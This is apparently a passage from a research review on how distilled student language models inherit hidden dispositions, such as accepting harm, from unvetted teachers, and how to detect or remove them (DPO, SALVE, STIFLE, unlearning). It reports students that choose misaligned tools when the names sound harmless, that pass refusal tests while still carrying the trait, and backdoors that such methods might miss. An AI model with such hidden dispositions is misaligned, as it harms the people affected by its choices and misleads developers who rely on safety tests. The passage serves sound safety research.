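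General DPO barely changed the students' exam scores. Its main drawback was that it made Granite too cautious. When only property was at risk, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student chose the operational goal 92.7% of the time before general DPO and 75.4% after it. With targeted DPO, the rate was 84.8%, but harm avoidance improved less.

After general DPO, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 4.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests if it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher and 7.0% if it had learned from the original one. A developer relying on this refusal test might have wrongly judged the harm-accepting teacher's student to be the safer of the two.

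Results on the tool-use test PropensityBench raise a similar concern. When Granite's harm-accepting student used any tool, it chose the misaligned one 74.7% of the time before general DPO and 26.4% afterwards. But when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name, the rate fell only from 86.4% to 70.4%, although the tool's description still included the harmful consequences. The student seems to have learned mainly to avoid alarming names. The 26.4% figure may also be too low, because more than half of this student's scenarios ended unfinished.

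The safety fine-tuning made the students much worse. The harm-accepting teacher's students lost 15 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 27 points (Granite) on science questions, and they complied with at least 60% of HarmBench's requests. The loss of ability suggests that the training damaged the students broadly, and its peak learning rate was 20 times the one used for DPO, so these results don't show that safety fine-tuning is generally harmful.

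A company may also receive a student that somebody else distilled, without its training data. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small correction to the student's weights for this case. The method uses preference pairs to set the direction of the correction and a substitute dataset to estimate which changes would disturb the student's existing predictions. On small GPT-2 students, a measure of ethical preference improved by 5% to 9% and one of truthfulness by 2% to 5%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. Shubham and colleagues did not test whether the correction removes a trait inherited from the teacher.

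### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Targeted DPO works only if the developer already knows which disposition to correct, and an unvetted teacher may have one that nobody has thought to test for. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method meant to identify the trait from the training data before anyone trains a student on it. If a model wrote the data while following a hidden instruction, that instruction should make the same model predict the data better than any other instruction would. SALVE first tunes a set of numbers that takes the instruction's place. It then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best help the model predict the data.

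SALVE identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences. It only detects the trait, so the developer would still have to discard the data or correct the student. The reasoning behind it also depends on the same model writing the data and doing the search. There may be no instruction that makes an ordinary transformer reproduce the habits of an unfamiliar teacher.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while different tasks call for different skills. The developer has the teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks, trains a separate copy of the student on each, and records how the weights changed. The estimated direction of the trait is

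$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1} \bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between tasks.

Suppose training on three tasks moves the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 units in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 units in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the skill dominates the average change. The variances are 0.02 and 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the trait now dominates. (This simple division works because the two sets of movements are uncorrelated.)

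The developer can then subtract some or all of the student's movement in the estimated direction. Egan and colleagues tested this with nine favourite animals and ten tasks, including number sequences, mathematics and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks. They report that subtracting a suitable amount removed the preference without harming performance on the task.

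To choose that amount, the developer has to test for the trait, and so must first identify it. Egan and colleagues did this by exaggerating the change. When they subtracted roughly five to eight times the student's movement, the model began to mention the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Task performance had collapsed by then, but the developer would use this version only to identify the trait.

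STIFLE always returns some direction, even when the teacher has no harmful trait. In these experiments, the teacher was the student's own base model with an added instruction to love an animal, so the data had little else in common. An unfamiliar teacher would probably also have a consistent style, level of detail and way of reasoning, and STIFLE might find one of those instead. It would also tend to miss a backdoor, which by design affects only a few answers.

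Some evidence suggests that an attitude to risk also corresponds to a direction in the weights. Tang and Yen took a student of a harm-avoiding teacher and gradually moved its weights towards those of a harm-accepting teacher's student. The further they moved the weights, the more often the model accepted harm. A random change of the same size had no comparable effect. But they needed both students to find this direction, and nobody appears to have tested whether STIFLE could find it with only one teacher.

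### Starting from fresh weights

Unlearning is further training that makes a model stop showing an ability, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon. The ability may remain in the weights, and a little more training can then bring it back. Prasanna and colleagues summarise *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) as finding that distilling the unlearned model into a fresh student does not pass on the abilities that remained hidden in the teacher.

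The fresh weights are enough to explain why the student lacks the hidden ability. It starts without the ability, and training on the teacher's outputs no longer instills it. Both would be true even if the student had exactly the teacher's architecture. A converted model might keep the ability despite its new architecture, because the weights it inherits could carry the ability over.

The result also concerns abilities that the teacher has stopped showing. The attitude of Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher still showed in its ordinary science answers, and its students had never shared its weights. A developer could try to suppress the attitude in the teacher before distilling, but would have to know about it and suppress it thoroughly enough that the answers no longer carried it. An approved transformer that is already pretrained isn't fresh in this sense either, since it may have learned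 the unwanted ability from its own data.

### How the methods compare

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Granite.

| Method | Effect on the trait | Cost in capability | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping divergence tokens | Gap between students of opposite teachers down 29% and 59% | None significant | A contrasting teacher |
| Rewriting | Significant gap in all nine pairings | Usually small | A rewriter tested for its own influence |
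| Replacing half the answers | Harm-accepting teacher's student up 16 and 10 points | None significant | A trusted teacher |
| General DPO | Harm-accepting teacher's student up 8 and 37 points | Small in exams, excess caution in Granite | Preference pairs |
| Safety fine-tuning, as tested | Harm-accepting teacher's student down 28 and 24 points | 15 and 27 points in science | Safety answers |
| STIFLE | Removed animal preferences | Little | Teacher data for several tasks |
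| Distillation after unlearning | Left hidden abilities behind | Depends on how well the fresh student learns | A teacher that no longer shows the ability |

Neither Tang and Yen nor Egan and colleagues tested their methods on a student with a different architecture. Tang and Yen's students came from other model families but were apparently all transformers, and Egan and colleagues' students were copies of the teacher's base model. The small GPT-2 students that Shubham and colleagues repaired had a GPT-2 teacher.

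Most of these methods could be applied to a state-space student with little change. Skipping, rewriting and replacing alter only the training text or the loss, DPO requires only the student's probabilities, and STIFLE requires several students that start from the same weights. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, since it already differed widely between Granite and Qwen2.5-7B.
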